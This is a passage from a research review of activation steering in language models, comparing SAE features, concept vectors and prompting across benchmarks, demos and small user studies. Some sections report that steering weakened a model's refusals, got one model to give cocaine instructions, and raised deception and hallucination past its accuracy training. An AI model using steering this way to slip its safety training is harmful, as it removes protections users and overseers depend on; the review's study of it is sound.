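The scores are whole numbers, so the lowest value S can take above zero is 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most about one in six SAE-steered replies scored above zero on all three criteria, even at the best steering strength the researchers could find. The rest left out the concept, ignored the instruction or were not coherent English.

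Prompting's score also rose by half from the 2B model to the 9B model, while the score for SAE features hardly changed. With every steering method, replies followed the instruction less well as the steering strength increased.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed for the benchmark, was an exception to steering's poor results. It changes activations along a single direction, as a demo does, and it nearly matched prompting at one layer of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698). It learned its vector from 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas an SAE learns its features before anyone has chosen a concept. A demo built on a method like ReFT-r1 could work much better, but its developers would have to train a vector for each concept it offered.

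Wu and colleagues raised a serious objection to the SAE result themselves. Neuronpedia's labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas, so the low score partly reflects bad labels. When they instead chose the features that best separated the labelled examples, the score fell slightly, to 0.157. That doesn't settle the matter, since a feature that is good at detecting a concept may be poor at producing it.

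The other objection is that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train chat models to follow written instructions. This is a good reason not to treat AxBench as a measure of how well researchers understand the inside of a model. But it doesn't matter to someone who just wants a chatbot to mention baseball, because they can use either method and prompting works better.

### Choosing features by a different method

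In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested the objection about labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. Unlike Neuronpedia's labels, which a language model wrote, these came from the people who wrote the posts.

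They then ran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, clamping each feature at twenty different values and keeping the best. For several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA and far above the SAE result Wu and colleagues had reported. A random sample of 100 features with their ordinary Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as that earlier result. Prompting also improved, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and stayed ahead.

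Part of the gain came from which features Jørgensen and Hansen picked. When they switched back to the original Neuronpedia labels for the features their method had selected, those features still steered better than random ones.

This is good evidence that SAEs contain features that steer well, and that AxBench understated them. It is weaker evidence about whether a visitor can get a particular concept, because the test kept only the 50 best matches. Forum tags mostly name subjects of discussion, so someone who wants a particular tone of voice may still find nothing. Jørgensen and Hansen were unenthusiastic about practical use. They described feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production and possibly more useful for checking whether a label is right.

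### Rebuilding Golden Gate Claude around the Eiffel Tower

AxBench's scores are hard to reconcile with how persistently Golden Gate Claude talked about its bridge. The builder of the Eiffel Tower imitation tried to reconcile them. The imitation ran on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone can download, and the builder scored it on AxBench's three criteria, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss as the judge.

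The builder searched Neuronpedia and found 19 features that were clearly about the Eiffel Tower, rejecting others that were about Paris, towers in general or fragments such as "iff". Middle layers are commonly thought to carry more abstract concepts, so the builder started with layer 15 of 32. That layer had only one clear candidate, feature 21576, whose highest recorded activation was 4.77.

In the builder's early tests on Neuronpedia's steering page, no single strength worked for two different questions. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, as the builder wanted, but at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the builder asked for ideas for starting a business, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Above 20, almost everything was gibberish, although Anthropic's multiples of five to ten times the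 maximum would have meant strengths of roughly 24 to 48.

A systematic sweep of steering strengths over 50 instructions showed the same pattern. At low strengths, the model behaved normally and never mentioned the tower. In a narrow band above that, it started to mention the tower, but its fluency and attention to the instruction dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, it wrote things like "E E E E E" and stopped mentioning the tower. The best strength was about half the typical length of the activations at that layer, or about twice the feature's maximum recorded activation.

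The builder then compared the steered model at its best strength with an unsteered one given a system prompt to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. On 400 instructions, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model beat it on every measure, scoring 1.55 for fluency and 1.67 overall, compared with 0.44 overall for the steered model.

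The steered model's overall score was 0.44, less than half the harmonic mean of its three averages, which would be about 1.0. The score is lower because the judge scored each reply separately, and the replies that mentioned the tower were often not the ones that read well. By the same arithmetic as before, at most 44% of the replies can have avoided a zero. A visitor who saw only the best few would have greatly overrated the model.

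Clamping the feature instead of adding to it produced more mentions of the tower with no loss of fluency, although Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective on Gemma. The builder suspected that the model might have features that counteract the steering, and that clamping overrides them. Making the model's word choices less random and penalising repeated words improved fluency.

Steering more features barely improved the overall score. The builder steered eight features across four layers and used an optimisation program to search for the best combination of strengths. Fluency and instruction-following rose a little, while mentions of the tower fell slightly. The features may have been near-duplicates, since at least two of them shared several of the texts that activated them most. Alternatively, the program may have missed the best combination, because scores varied so much between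 replies that it was hard to tell a good setting from a lucky one.

Prompting was still ahead of steering at the end. The builder had hoped the prompted model would mention the tower naturally, but its mentions seemed perfunctory. The scores measure whether the steered model remained usable, and for this concept on this small model, it mostly didn't. People enjoyed Golden Gate Claude because it seemed to believe it was a bridge, and the scores weren't designed to capture that.

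### Personality, knowledge and style

Steering a model towards a single landmark is a narrow test of the method. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from using double spaces to impersonating Marie Curie. They computed each steering vector as the difference in mean activations between prompts that encouraged the behaviour and prompts that discouraged it, then added it at layer 15 at strengths from 1 to 20. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

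| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Written instruction, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates and vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better than a prompt on personality and misaligned behaviour, and much worse on characters and real people. Its results on formatting were inconsistent, as it could produce double spacing but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

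Bas and Novak argue that steering can change a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge. For instance, a vector might make the model sound like a scientist without making it recall Marie Curie's biography. This explanation fits the public figures well but the stock characters less well, because playing a vegan advocate takes little specialised knowledge, and Goodfire easily got a larger Llama to talk like a pirate.

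The advantage on personality traits may also be smaller than it looks. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) excluded cases where the unsteered reply already showed the target concept, such as an academic tone in a summary of an academic paper. Bas and Novak compared steering only with prompting, not with the unsteered model. A helpful chatbot already shows some of the traits they tested, including agreeableness and conscientiousness, so much of a score of 90 may come from the model's ordinary behavior.

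Steering made replies much less coherent and relevant than prompting did. Average coherence was 49.3, against about 88 for the prompted models, and average relevance to the question was 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4. These averages seem to include the strongest settings, where replies became completely incoherent, so a careful user would probably get better results. Still, coherence fell steadily as strength rose, and no setting gave a strong effect without reducing quality. Most behaviours peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded.

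Steering beat prompting by the most on behaviours that few users would want. It raised the score for hallucination (making things up) by more than 60 points compared with prompting. Perhaps training a chatbot to be accurate makes it less likely to follow an instruction to invent facts, and steering gets around that training.

Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the two sets of examples were in the model's activations and how well the resulting vector steered. They had expected sets that were further apart to produce better vectors. A demo's maker therefore can't use this measure to tell which vectors will work, and has to test each one. Using more examples did help, because vectors built from larger sets could be turned up further before the replies collapsed.

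*When is Your LLM Steerable?* also found that steering worked less well on surface features of a text than on more abstract ideas. The workable strength depended on how the researchers made the vector. On two small models, vectors from one common method needed about twenty times the strength of vectors from another to have a similar effect.

### Concept vectors and larger models

The strongest case for steering is a paper published in *Science* in February 2026, led by Mikhail Belkin of the University of California San Diego and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of MIT. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the team identified and steered 512 concepts, such as fears, moods and locations, in some of the largest open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek. The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi.

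The team does not use SAEs. An early version of the method is set out in *Aggregate and conquer* by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025). The researchers collect prompts that do and don't involve a concept, record the model's activations at each layer, and train a small predictor to tell the two groups apart. They then ask which direction in the activations the predictor is most sensitive to. For each example i, they calculate the gradient gᵢ, a list of numbers showing how the prediction would change if each entry of the activation were nudged. They combine the gradients into a table:

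M = (g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ) / n

Here gᵢgᵢᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in gᵢ, including each entry with itself. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction in which M is largest.

The method doesn't average the gradients because large gradients with opposite signs would cancel out. For example, if three examples have the gradients (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0, 0.33), which suggests that only the second entry matters. The first diagonal entry of M is (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6, the second is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.33, and the other entries are zero. The top direction is therefore (1, 0), which corresponds to the entry that the predictor depends on most.

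Steering adds each layer's vector at that layer for every token, with all the vectors scaled by the same strength. Beaglehole and colleagues used a weighted sum of vectors to steer towards two concepts at once, getting dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. This doesn't conflict with the Eiffel Tower builder's result, because the builder had combined several features for one concept.

Finding a vector took less than a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 examples, which would suit a public demo well. A visitor could describe almost any concept and get a vector for it without relying on an SAE or its labels.

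UC San Diego reports that steering also improved models' performance on narrow tasks such as translating code from Python to C++. It could also weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and one steered model gave instructions for using cocaine. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude, but they observed that newer and larger models were easier to steer.

That last finding is a reason to be cautious about all the negative results above, because AxBench, the Eiffel Tower model and Bas and Novak's study all used models with nine billion parameters or fewer. Claude 3 Sonnet was probably much larger, which may be why it could hold a conversation at settings that would have made the Eiffel Tower model produce gibberish. But a model that is easier to steer may also be better at following instructions. In AxBench, prompting worked better on larger models but most steering methods did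 not, so the gap between them grew.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* that the original method's success depended on which token it took activations from. The method used one fixed token at the end of each prompt, part of the hidden formatting that introduces the assistant's reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, this successfully steered 49.3% of the 512 concepts, including 99% of moods but only about 10% of fears. Using a slightly earlier formatting token raised the success rate for fears to 74.5% but lowered it for moods to 72.5%.

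Davarmanesh and colleagues used attention to choose the token for each layer instead of guessing. Attention is the mechanism that controls how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. Half their prompts began with a phrase that evoked the concept, such as an instruction to speak as someone afraid of marriage, and at each layer they picked the token that drew most heavily on that phrase. This raised the success rate to 78.2%. It reached about 95% when they also changed how they trained the predictor and which layers they steered.

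These results weaken Bas and Novak's conclusion that characters and experts cannot be steered. Using the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, Davarmanesh and colleagues steered 62.7% of personas and 78.6% of academic experts by choosing the token in this way, before they made the other two changes. Bas and Novak steered only one layer with one recipe, and they acknowledged that other layers might have worked better for some behaviours. Some of their attempts probably failed because they had not found the right vector.

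Davarmanesh and colleagues counted a concept as impossible to steer when the replies were not associated with it, so their 95% figure doesn't measure what else steering changed. A model could pass by sounding terrified of marriage even if it answered the question badly. AxBench would score that reply zero, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

To make a vector for a fear of marriage, the researchers first tell the model to personify someone with that fear, then extract the difference that instruction makes to its activations. For a concept like this, a user could type the instruction instead. Steering has a clearer advantage where prompts tend to fail, as with the refusals, or where someone wants to increase an effect gradually.

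### How far to trust the judges

Language models scored the steered replies in AxBench, the Eiffel Tower test and Bas and Novak's study, and may have scored them too low. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge had given a concept score of zero to some replies about a closely related topic, or even the right one. The judge in the Eiffel Tower test sometimes did not count mentions of Paris or a large metal structure. A prompted model usually names the concept outright, so a literal judge probably scores it higher than a steered one.

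Bas and Novak warned that their judge might also be biased in favor of steering at high strengths, because it might reward exaggerated caricatures over subtle, realistic performances.

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to check this by asking a small group of Danish bachelor's students to rate replies. The students scored some things higher than the language model did, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the model favoured one method over another. The group was too small to settle the question, and the researchers suggested that a more thorough study with people might be worthwhile.

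## Studies that gave steering controls to participants

Language models did most of the judging in those tests, and the researchers chose the prompts. A few groups have instead given steering controls to people who had something to write or ask. These studies are small, and those that compared the controls with an ordinary chat window had 12 to 16 participants each. Their designers also had to choose which controls participants would see, a choice that Neuronpedia leaves to its visitors.

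### An interface for people who have never steered

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, a design paper from December 2025, presents an interface meant to let lay people steer a model. The interface is built on Goodfire's Ember and uses Llama 3.1 8B. The paper argues that existing tools put flexibility ahead of intuition and overwhelm people with choices about what to ask the model and which features to change, which is a fair description of Neuronpedia's steering page.

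Two phases of user research guided the design. From user testing, the team concluded that the most valuable use of steering for lay people was creating personas, versions of the model with a character suited to a particular job. This seems plausible because finding good features takes work, and people can reuse a persona in many conversations, whereas someone who wants one shorter reply will just ask for it. However, testers seeing value in personas is weaker evidence than testers continuing to use them.

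The finished interface had simpler steering controls and made it easy to compare replies. The team tested it during the design work to improve it, and again at the end to evaluate it. The tests examined how to represent features, how to help people build an intuition for what steering does, and how to reduce the "blank slate problem" of facing an empty screen without knowing what to try.

Those questions are about whether people can understand and operate the interface. A tester could find it clear and still get a better persona by typing a sentence that describes one. Bas and Novak's results, from a Llama model of the same size, suggest that this would depend on the persona. A patient, cheerful tutor, defined mostly by personality traits, might suit steering better than a pirate. To find out, researchers could ask the same people to make the same persona by steering and by prompting, then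 have someone who doesn't know which method was used rate the replies.

The team published its code, but Goodfire has since deprecated the API the code relies on, so anyone who wants to use the interface again would have to connect it to another steering service.

### Steerable Chatbots

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, avoided the problem of too many options by making steering vectors in advance for selected pairs of opposite preferences, such as budget and luxury. Each pair used a single vector. Steering in one direction made the chatbot recommend a Michelin-starred restaurant, and steering in the other made it recommend Olive Garden, an inexpensive American chain. These vectors changed what the model recommended, whereas most of the demos changed its topic or manner.

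The team built three chatbots on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and each obtained the user's preferences differently. In SELECT, users set the steering themselves. In CALIBRATE, they chose between pairs of examples, and the chatbot worked out the setting from their choices. LEARN was meant to pick up preferences as people used it. Fourteen participants tried all three and a fourth version, PROMPT, in which they could only write instructions.

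Bo and colleagues concluded that steering could align conversations with users' unstated preferences. But participants' ratings of perceived control, satisfaction and likelihood of use did not differ significantly between the interfaces. Some participants cared most about direct control, and others about ease of use or being able to see what the system was doing.

With 14 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the result doesn't show that the interfaces were equally good. The researchers acknowledged that their prompting baseline was weak. That should have made steering look better by comparison, so the lack of a clear advantage in the ratings is a little more discouraging.

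### How DimSteer chooses its sliders

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) has the model suggest steering controls for each writing request, since a menu that designers write in advance can't suit every text. The system is the most thoroughly documented attempt so far to give ordinary users activation steering as a writing tool.

When a user asks for a text, the system has Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, write 30 different replies. It averages the layer 21 activations over each reply, which gives 30 vectors. It then uses principal component analysis, as Lu and colleagues did with their role vectors, to find the directions along which the vectors differ most. Up to three of these directions become sliders.

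A second model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, names each slider by comparing replies from its two ends. The sliders were Vivid, Sensational and Atmosphere for a description of a packed night market, and Urgency, Formality and Directness for an urgent message about a production crash. These labels have an advantage over the SAE labels on Neuronpedia because they describe how the model's replies differ, not which texts activate a feature. They can mislead if the model changes in some other way when a user steers the model past the range of the 30 replies.

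In an earlier evaluation of this method, eight people wrote 245 requests for sliders across 20 prompts. About 73% of the directions the method found matched a request. Together they covered about 44% of the kinds of change requested, though two sliders per prompt could have covered at most about 52%. People therefore tend to find the sliders relevant, but many of the changes they want have no slider.

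Users can type in an attribute that the sampled directions don't cover and get a custom slider for it. The system makes the slider's vector from contrasting examples that it generates.

All sliders work by addition, with one change to the basic rule:

x' = x + ‖x‖(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the activation, each v is a slider's unit-length direction, and each α is a slider's setting, between −1.5 and 1.5. The rule applies to each token as the model generates it. Multiplying by ‖x‖ makes each setting a proportion of the activation's length, so a single range can serve every slider, unlike on Neuronpedia.

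The toy activation x = (2, 1, 0) from earlier has a length of about 2.24. With the direction v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), a setting of 0.5 adds a push of length 1.12 and gives about (2, 1.67, 0.89). When the activations are rescaled to length 1, the first entry, which stood for what the user had asked about, falls from 0.89 to 0.73. At the maximum setting of 1.5, the activation becomes about (2, 3.01, 2.68), and the rescaled first entry falls to 0.44. These changes are large, but much smaller than the one in the earlier clamping example. The limit applies to each slider separately, and the sampled directions are at right angles to each other, so three sliders at their ends add up to a push about 2.6 times as long as the activation.

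Mallavarapu and Gu chose the range for users by reading the output at settings up to 3 and keeping those where the text stayed fluent and on task.

### What the DimSteer participants did

Sixteen people took part, all with some experience writing prompts. Thirteen used AI tools for writing or editing every day. Each participant revised the same five drafts in two interfaces, typing instructions to the model in one and using the sliders in the other. Four of the writing tasks were the same for everyone, and the fifth was the participant's own. Half the participants started with each interface. Qwen3.5-4B wrote the text in both, so a better model can't explain any difference between them.

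Before each task, participants wrote a sentence or two about what they meant to change. In the slider condition, they did this before seeing the slider labels. The full DimSteer system also accepts typed instructions, but the researchers wanted to study the effect of the sliders alone, so they told participants to rely on the sliders.

The table gives the main results. Ratings are medians on a scale from 1 to 7, and the last four rows show how many participants chose each interface.

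| Measure | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Average time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Revisions per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| "I could get the text to match what I had in mind" | 5 | 6 |
| Required less effort | 2 people | 14 people |
| Preferred overall | 5 people | 11 people |
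| Felt more in control | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would use for own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

All 16 participants rated mental demand and frustration lower with the sliders, and each was faster on average. Goodwill may explain part of the drop in ratings, since participants could presumably tell which interface the researchers had invented, but it is less likely to explain the faster times.

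People made slightly more changes with the sliders than with typed instructions, but each change took roughly 0.7 minutes instead of about 1.6. A new slider setting took about 15 seconds to produce a draft, so people may have spent around a minute of each task waiting. The sliders mostly saved them the time it takes to work out what is wrong with a draft and put it into words.

### Less effort is not more control

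Fourteen of the 16 participants found the sliders less effortful, but only nine felt more in control with them. Sliders can reduce effort without adding control because they make certain changes very easy and leave out all the others. For example, someone might want the night market described from a stallholder's point of view, which none of the three sliders can do. They might move Atmosphere up, like the new draft better, and settle for it after three minutes with little thought. With a typed instruction, they would have had to work out what they wanted and explain it, but they might then have got it.

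One participant who preferred typing valued "the freedom to explain what exactly I want". Five of the 16 participants made custom sliders, so the suggested ones did not always meet their needs. Several people asked for sliders and typing together, which the full system offers. As Mallavarapu and Gu point out, the rule against typing in the slider condition probably lowered participants' sense of control, so the even split may not hold for the full system.

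The even split is also weak evidence that there was no difference. With 16 people choosing between two options, a split must be at least 13 to 3 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even if 70% of all such writers felt more in control with sliders, a study of this size would get a split that lopsided only about one time in four. The 11 to 5 overall preference for the sliders is not statistically significant either.

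All 16 participants in the study agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in writing. One person wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, found a slider called Dissonance, and said "I couldn't think of how to describe it". Another had asked for "more seriousness" and recognised Formality as what they had meant. The definition of control used so far assumes that people know what they want beforehand, but some of these participants only found out when they saw a slider's label.

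People may tend to like whatever suggestions they see. This is hard to rule out from the ratings, because participants judged the suggestions after seeing them and never saw any deliberately irrelevant ones.

Ratings were lukewarm on the second half of the definition, which concerns unwanted changes. Participants mostly agreed that the labels described what the sliders did (median 5, where 4 is neutral). They were less sure that the sliders changed *only* what the labels described. The median there was 4.5, and the ratings were not reliably above neutral. This doesn't prove that the sliders had side effects, but participants couldn't confidently say there were none. Thirteen participants used a view that marked what had changed between drafts, and nine kept it open throughout their slider tasks. Checking for changes this way is sensible when labels are approximate, but most steering demos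 offer at most two replies side by side.

Side effects were also unlikely to do harm in these tasks, because a description of an imaginary thunderstorm contains no facts to get wrong. Given Goodfire's experience with its pirate, a participant revising a report full of figures would have had good reason to check every figure.

No independent rater scored the finished drafts without knowing which interface had produced them, so the slider drafts might have been better, worse or about the same. Participants' sense of success was equally high in both conditions, but they were judging their own work and knew which interface they had used. Mallavarapu and Gu recommend that future studies add, among other things, blinded ratings of quality and of how well the content is preserved.

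### Was it the steering or the slider?

The two DimSteer conditions differed in several ways. In one, participants typed, thought up their own changes and had the model rewrite the text. In the other, they dragged a slider, chose from suggestions and steered the model's activations. The study can't show which difference reduced the effort. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge this and say their results leave open how much of the benefit comes from discovering the dimensions and how much from having sliders at all.

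They took a first step towards separating these by testing the suggestions without sliders. Eight more people saw two sets of three labels for each shared writing task, without knowing the source of either. One set came from DimSteer and the other from a commercial chatbot, GPT-5.6 Luna, which was asked for three useful controls. People preferred the DimSteer set in 21 of 32 comparisons, but when they judged labels one by one, they called slightly more of the chatbot's useful (84%, against 81% for DimSteer). In 29% of judgments of DimSteer's labels, people found the label useful and would not have thought of it themselves, compared with 17% for the chatbot's. So looking inside the model may turn up less obvious suggestions, but a designer could get a useful set of labels by asking a chatbot. The test doesn't show whether the labels would have worked as controls, because nobody moved a slider.

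Two other studies gave people sliders that do not touch the activations at all, and people liked those too.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, let users turn phrases in their own prompts into controls. A user who writes "a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs" can make "funny" a slider and "3 paragraphs" a counter. The slider works on the model's final probabilities for the next token. The system computes these once without the phrase (p₀) and once with it (p₁), and combines them:

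log p = log p₀ + λ(log p₁ − log p₀)

The slider sets λ between 0 and 3. At 0 the phrase has no effect, and at 1 it has the same effect as in an ordinary prompt. Suppose a word has a probability of 1% without "funny" and 4% with it. A λ of 0.5 gives 2% and a λ of 2 gives 16%, before the system rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The method exaggerates or softens the effect of words in the prompt without using a steering vector or an SAE.

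Twelve participants used this system and an ordinary chat window, both running Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues gave them target texts to imitate, such as an email in a certain tone and format, and allowed 15 minutes per interface. A rater who didn't know which interface had produced each text checked whether it met four preferences, and a second person reviewed the scores. Texts made with the controls met 3.61 of the four preferences on average, compared with 3.31 for those made in the chat window. The difference was reliable but small, about one more preference met in every three texts. Participants' sense of control differed much more, averaging 6.25 out of 7 with the controls and 4.08 in the chat window.

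One participant in the chat condition wanted a text shortened to about half its length, got one at about a fifth, and could only try to correct it by adding words like "slightly". Sliders solve this problem, but one participant had to try the maximum first to find out what the middle of the scale meant, and eight of the twelve participants thought typing alone was better for simple tasks.

These results are in some ways better than DimSteer's, particularly on control, but the studies aren't closely comparable. Participants here could still type new preferences when no control existed for them, which DimSteer's participants mostly could not do. They also had dropdown menus, a map of earlier versions and highlighting that showed which words each control had affected. Any of these features could have contributed to the sense of control. Still, activation steering clearly isn't necessary for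 it.

The other slider, which Panigrahi and August (2026) tested in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, is even simpler. It sets the complexity of a chat interface's explanation of a scientific topic on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini writes all five versions in advance from a single prompt, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. The slider only selects which version to show, so moving it changes nothing inside the model.

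Sixteen people tried an interface with a slider and the same interface without one, and 13 appreciated the flexibility. Seven typed the level they wanted into the chat, and one participant called the slider "a very quick and easy way" to do the same thing. DimSteer's participants said something similar about effort. People dragging a slider can't tell whether it alters activations, adjusts probabilities or swaps one finished text for another, and it may feel easier largely because they don't have to write the instruction.

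But the mechanism does affect whether the positions on a slider correspond to real differences in the output. Ten of the 16 participants wanted the five levels to be more distinct, and six could hardly tell some neighbouring ones apart. Panigrahi and August then measured the versions that several leading models wrote for 98 scientific questions. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased the amount of jargon at every step from level 1 to level 5 for only 46% of questions. If each of the four steps had been equally likely to raise or lower the amount of jargon, the figure would have been about 6%, so the model was clearly responding to the scale, though not reliably.

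Zhang and colleagues also checked how evenly their sliders worked, using an ordinary prompt containing a number, such as "formality: 2/7", for comparison. A language model rated how strongly each reply showed the attribute. Ideally, each one-point increase on the scale would raise the rating by one point. The average increase was 0.61 with their method and 0.32 with the numbered prompt. Written instructions are evidently poor at expressing degree, which gives some support to Eric Ho's case for continuous controls.

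Activation steering might do this job well and with less computation. Zhang and colleagues' formula appears to need an extra calculation for every slider at every token, while adding a vector takes almost no computation once the system has found the vector. But Zhang and colleagues did not test activation steering, and Mallavarapu and Gu tested no other kind of slider. The missing experiment would give participants the same labeled sliders for every task and, without telling them, connect the sliders to activation steering for some tasks and to adjusted probabilities or prewritten versions for others.

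## What informal demos can and cannot show about control

Four public demos let people chat with a steered model without writing any code. The table compares them.

| Demo | Model | Who chose the feature or vector | Strengths allowed | Time online | Unsteered reply shown | Session logs published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | One, which Anthropic did not state | About 24 hours, May 2024 | No | None known |
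| Goodfire's preview | Llama 3 8B Instruct | The visitor | From minus to plus the feature's recorded maximum | September 2024 until some time before February 2026 | Yes | None known |
| Neuronpedia's steering page | Several open models | The visitor | A slider, positive or negative | Still open | Yes | None known |
| Assistant Axis | Llama 3.3 70B | The researchers | One fixed floor | Since January 2026 | Yes | None known |

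None of the four demos offered a prompting baseline. Visitors typed whatever they liked, so they may have been attempting different things, and they were not asked what they wanted before they saw a reply. No logs were published, so the public evidence is mostly sessions that visitors chose to share.

The demos differ mainly in who chose the settings and how long outsiders could examine each demo. Golden Gate Claude closed before most people could have tested it systematically.

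### What a demo can show

A demo can show that a change inside a model causes a change in what it writes. At a temperature of 0, chance plays no part, so the steering must account for any difference between the steered and unsteered replies to the same prompt. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* relies on this reasoning when it adds the vector for a trait such as sycophancy and checks whether the behaviour appears.

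A difference between two replies does not show that the chosen direction is special, because steering in almost any direction may change the reply. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They steered a single neuron, one unit in one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, to make a fictional texting partner more guarded. To find it, they wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and looked for neurons that responded differently to the two sets.

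Three language models then rated new replies for distance, from 1 to 5, without knowing which were steered. One rater gave the unsteered model 1.17 on average and the steered model 2.92. The researchers also pushed three random neurons in the same layer equally hard, and those replies averaged between 1.50 and 1.83. By this rater's scores, pushing an arbitrary neuron produced about a fifth to two-fifths of the rise. A demo that makes a model "colder" or "more creative" therefore needs this check, though Golden Gate Claude hardly did, since an arbitrary push would be very unlikely to make a model talk about that bridge.

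Demos are also good at showing that a failure can happen. One session is enough to refute a claim that something never occurs, so the forbidden-topic game was informative even though only one person played it. Before searching for their own neuron, Chawla and Dhiman tried four ready-made recipes from Neuronary, a community catalogue of single neurons to steer. "Partner" inserted the word "partner" without changing how the character treated the other person, and "Sleepy" brought in talk of sleep. "Second Guesser" repeated the prompt or dropped the character, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive nonsense. They used their own prompts and a limited steering strength, so the recipes may work elsewhere, but someone who picks one by name can't count on getting the effect it describes.

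Third, a demo lets outsiders check a claim. *Banana in, Bostrom out*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the exact Neuronpedia settings behind two alarming outputs from a Qwen model: the temperature (0), the reply length (128 tokens), the layers to change (18 to 63), and which word to swap or remove. A reader can use these settings to see whether the same text appears. A match would confirm the output but not what it means, and one response to the post was that Qwen was simply writing a science-fiction story.

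### Why shared chats mislead

Suppose 10,000 people each have one chat with a steered model, and 10% of the chats are striking, meaning the reply is funny, alarming or uncannily on target. People share 5% of the striking chats and 0.2% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably realistic.

- Of the 1,000 striking chats, people share 50.
- Of the 9,000 others, they share 18.

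Someone who reads all 68 shared chats will find that 50 of them, or about 74%, are striking. The true figure is 10%.

A larger audience doesn't help. With a million chats, people would share 6,800, and 74% of those would still be striking. The reader could correct for the bias only by knowing how much more often people share striking chats than others. In general, if the true proportion is p and people share striking chats r times as often, the proportion among shared chats is

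q = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

Suppose 74% of shared transcripts are striking. If users are 25 times as likely to share a striking transcript as an ordinary one, the model was striking about 10% of the time. If they are 5 times as likely, it was striking 36% of the time, and if they are 100 times as likely, 2.7%. Shared transcripts don't show how strongly users favor striking ones, so they can't distinguish a model that nearly always does what the demo promises from one that rarely does.

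News coverage adds another round of selection. In November 2026, a user of X raised the activation of neuron 3838 in layer 34 of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and posted the violent fantasies that the model then wrote. The Vietnamese outlet VTC News reported in *Chatbot AI trở nên độc ác* ("AI chatbot turns cruel") that the posts quickly drew attention and that nobody had independently confirmed the result. One commenter asked how anyone could know that this wasn't the model's honesty neuron. Readers can't tell that from a single post, nor can they tell how many neurons the user tried first.

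A website called Neuron Personas provides a fuller record. Its makers took a model with 442,368 neurons, pushed each one up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. The site sorts replies into five categories, including normal and incoherent, and shows how common each category is for several models. In the introduction, the makers don't identify themselves or the model behind the main figures. The model may be Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has the same number of neurons (36 layers of 12,288), but other models could have the same count.

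Someone who posts a neuron that makes a model claim to be a sea captain has found one of tens of thousands of ways to get a strange identity, but only 3.9% of the attempts produced one.

Even this site makes the strange replies easier to find. Its searchable list contains the 34,220 personas, the 35,074 off-topic replies and only those 8,827 "changed assistant" replies that scored 6 or higher for weirdness. Personas therefore make up about 44% of the list, eleven times their share of all replies. This is sensible, since few people want to search through hundreds of thousands of ordinary answers, and anyone can still open an ordinary reply by entering the neuron's layer and number. Unlike a collection of screenshots, the site also publishes the totals, so a reader can correct for the selection.

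The site still provides little evidence about control. It records a model's self-descriptions in response to one question, and anyone who wanted a particular character would have to look for it among those that happened to appear.

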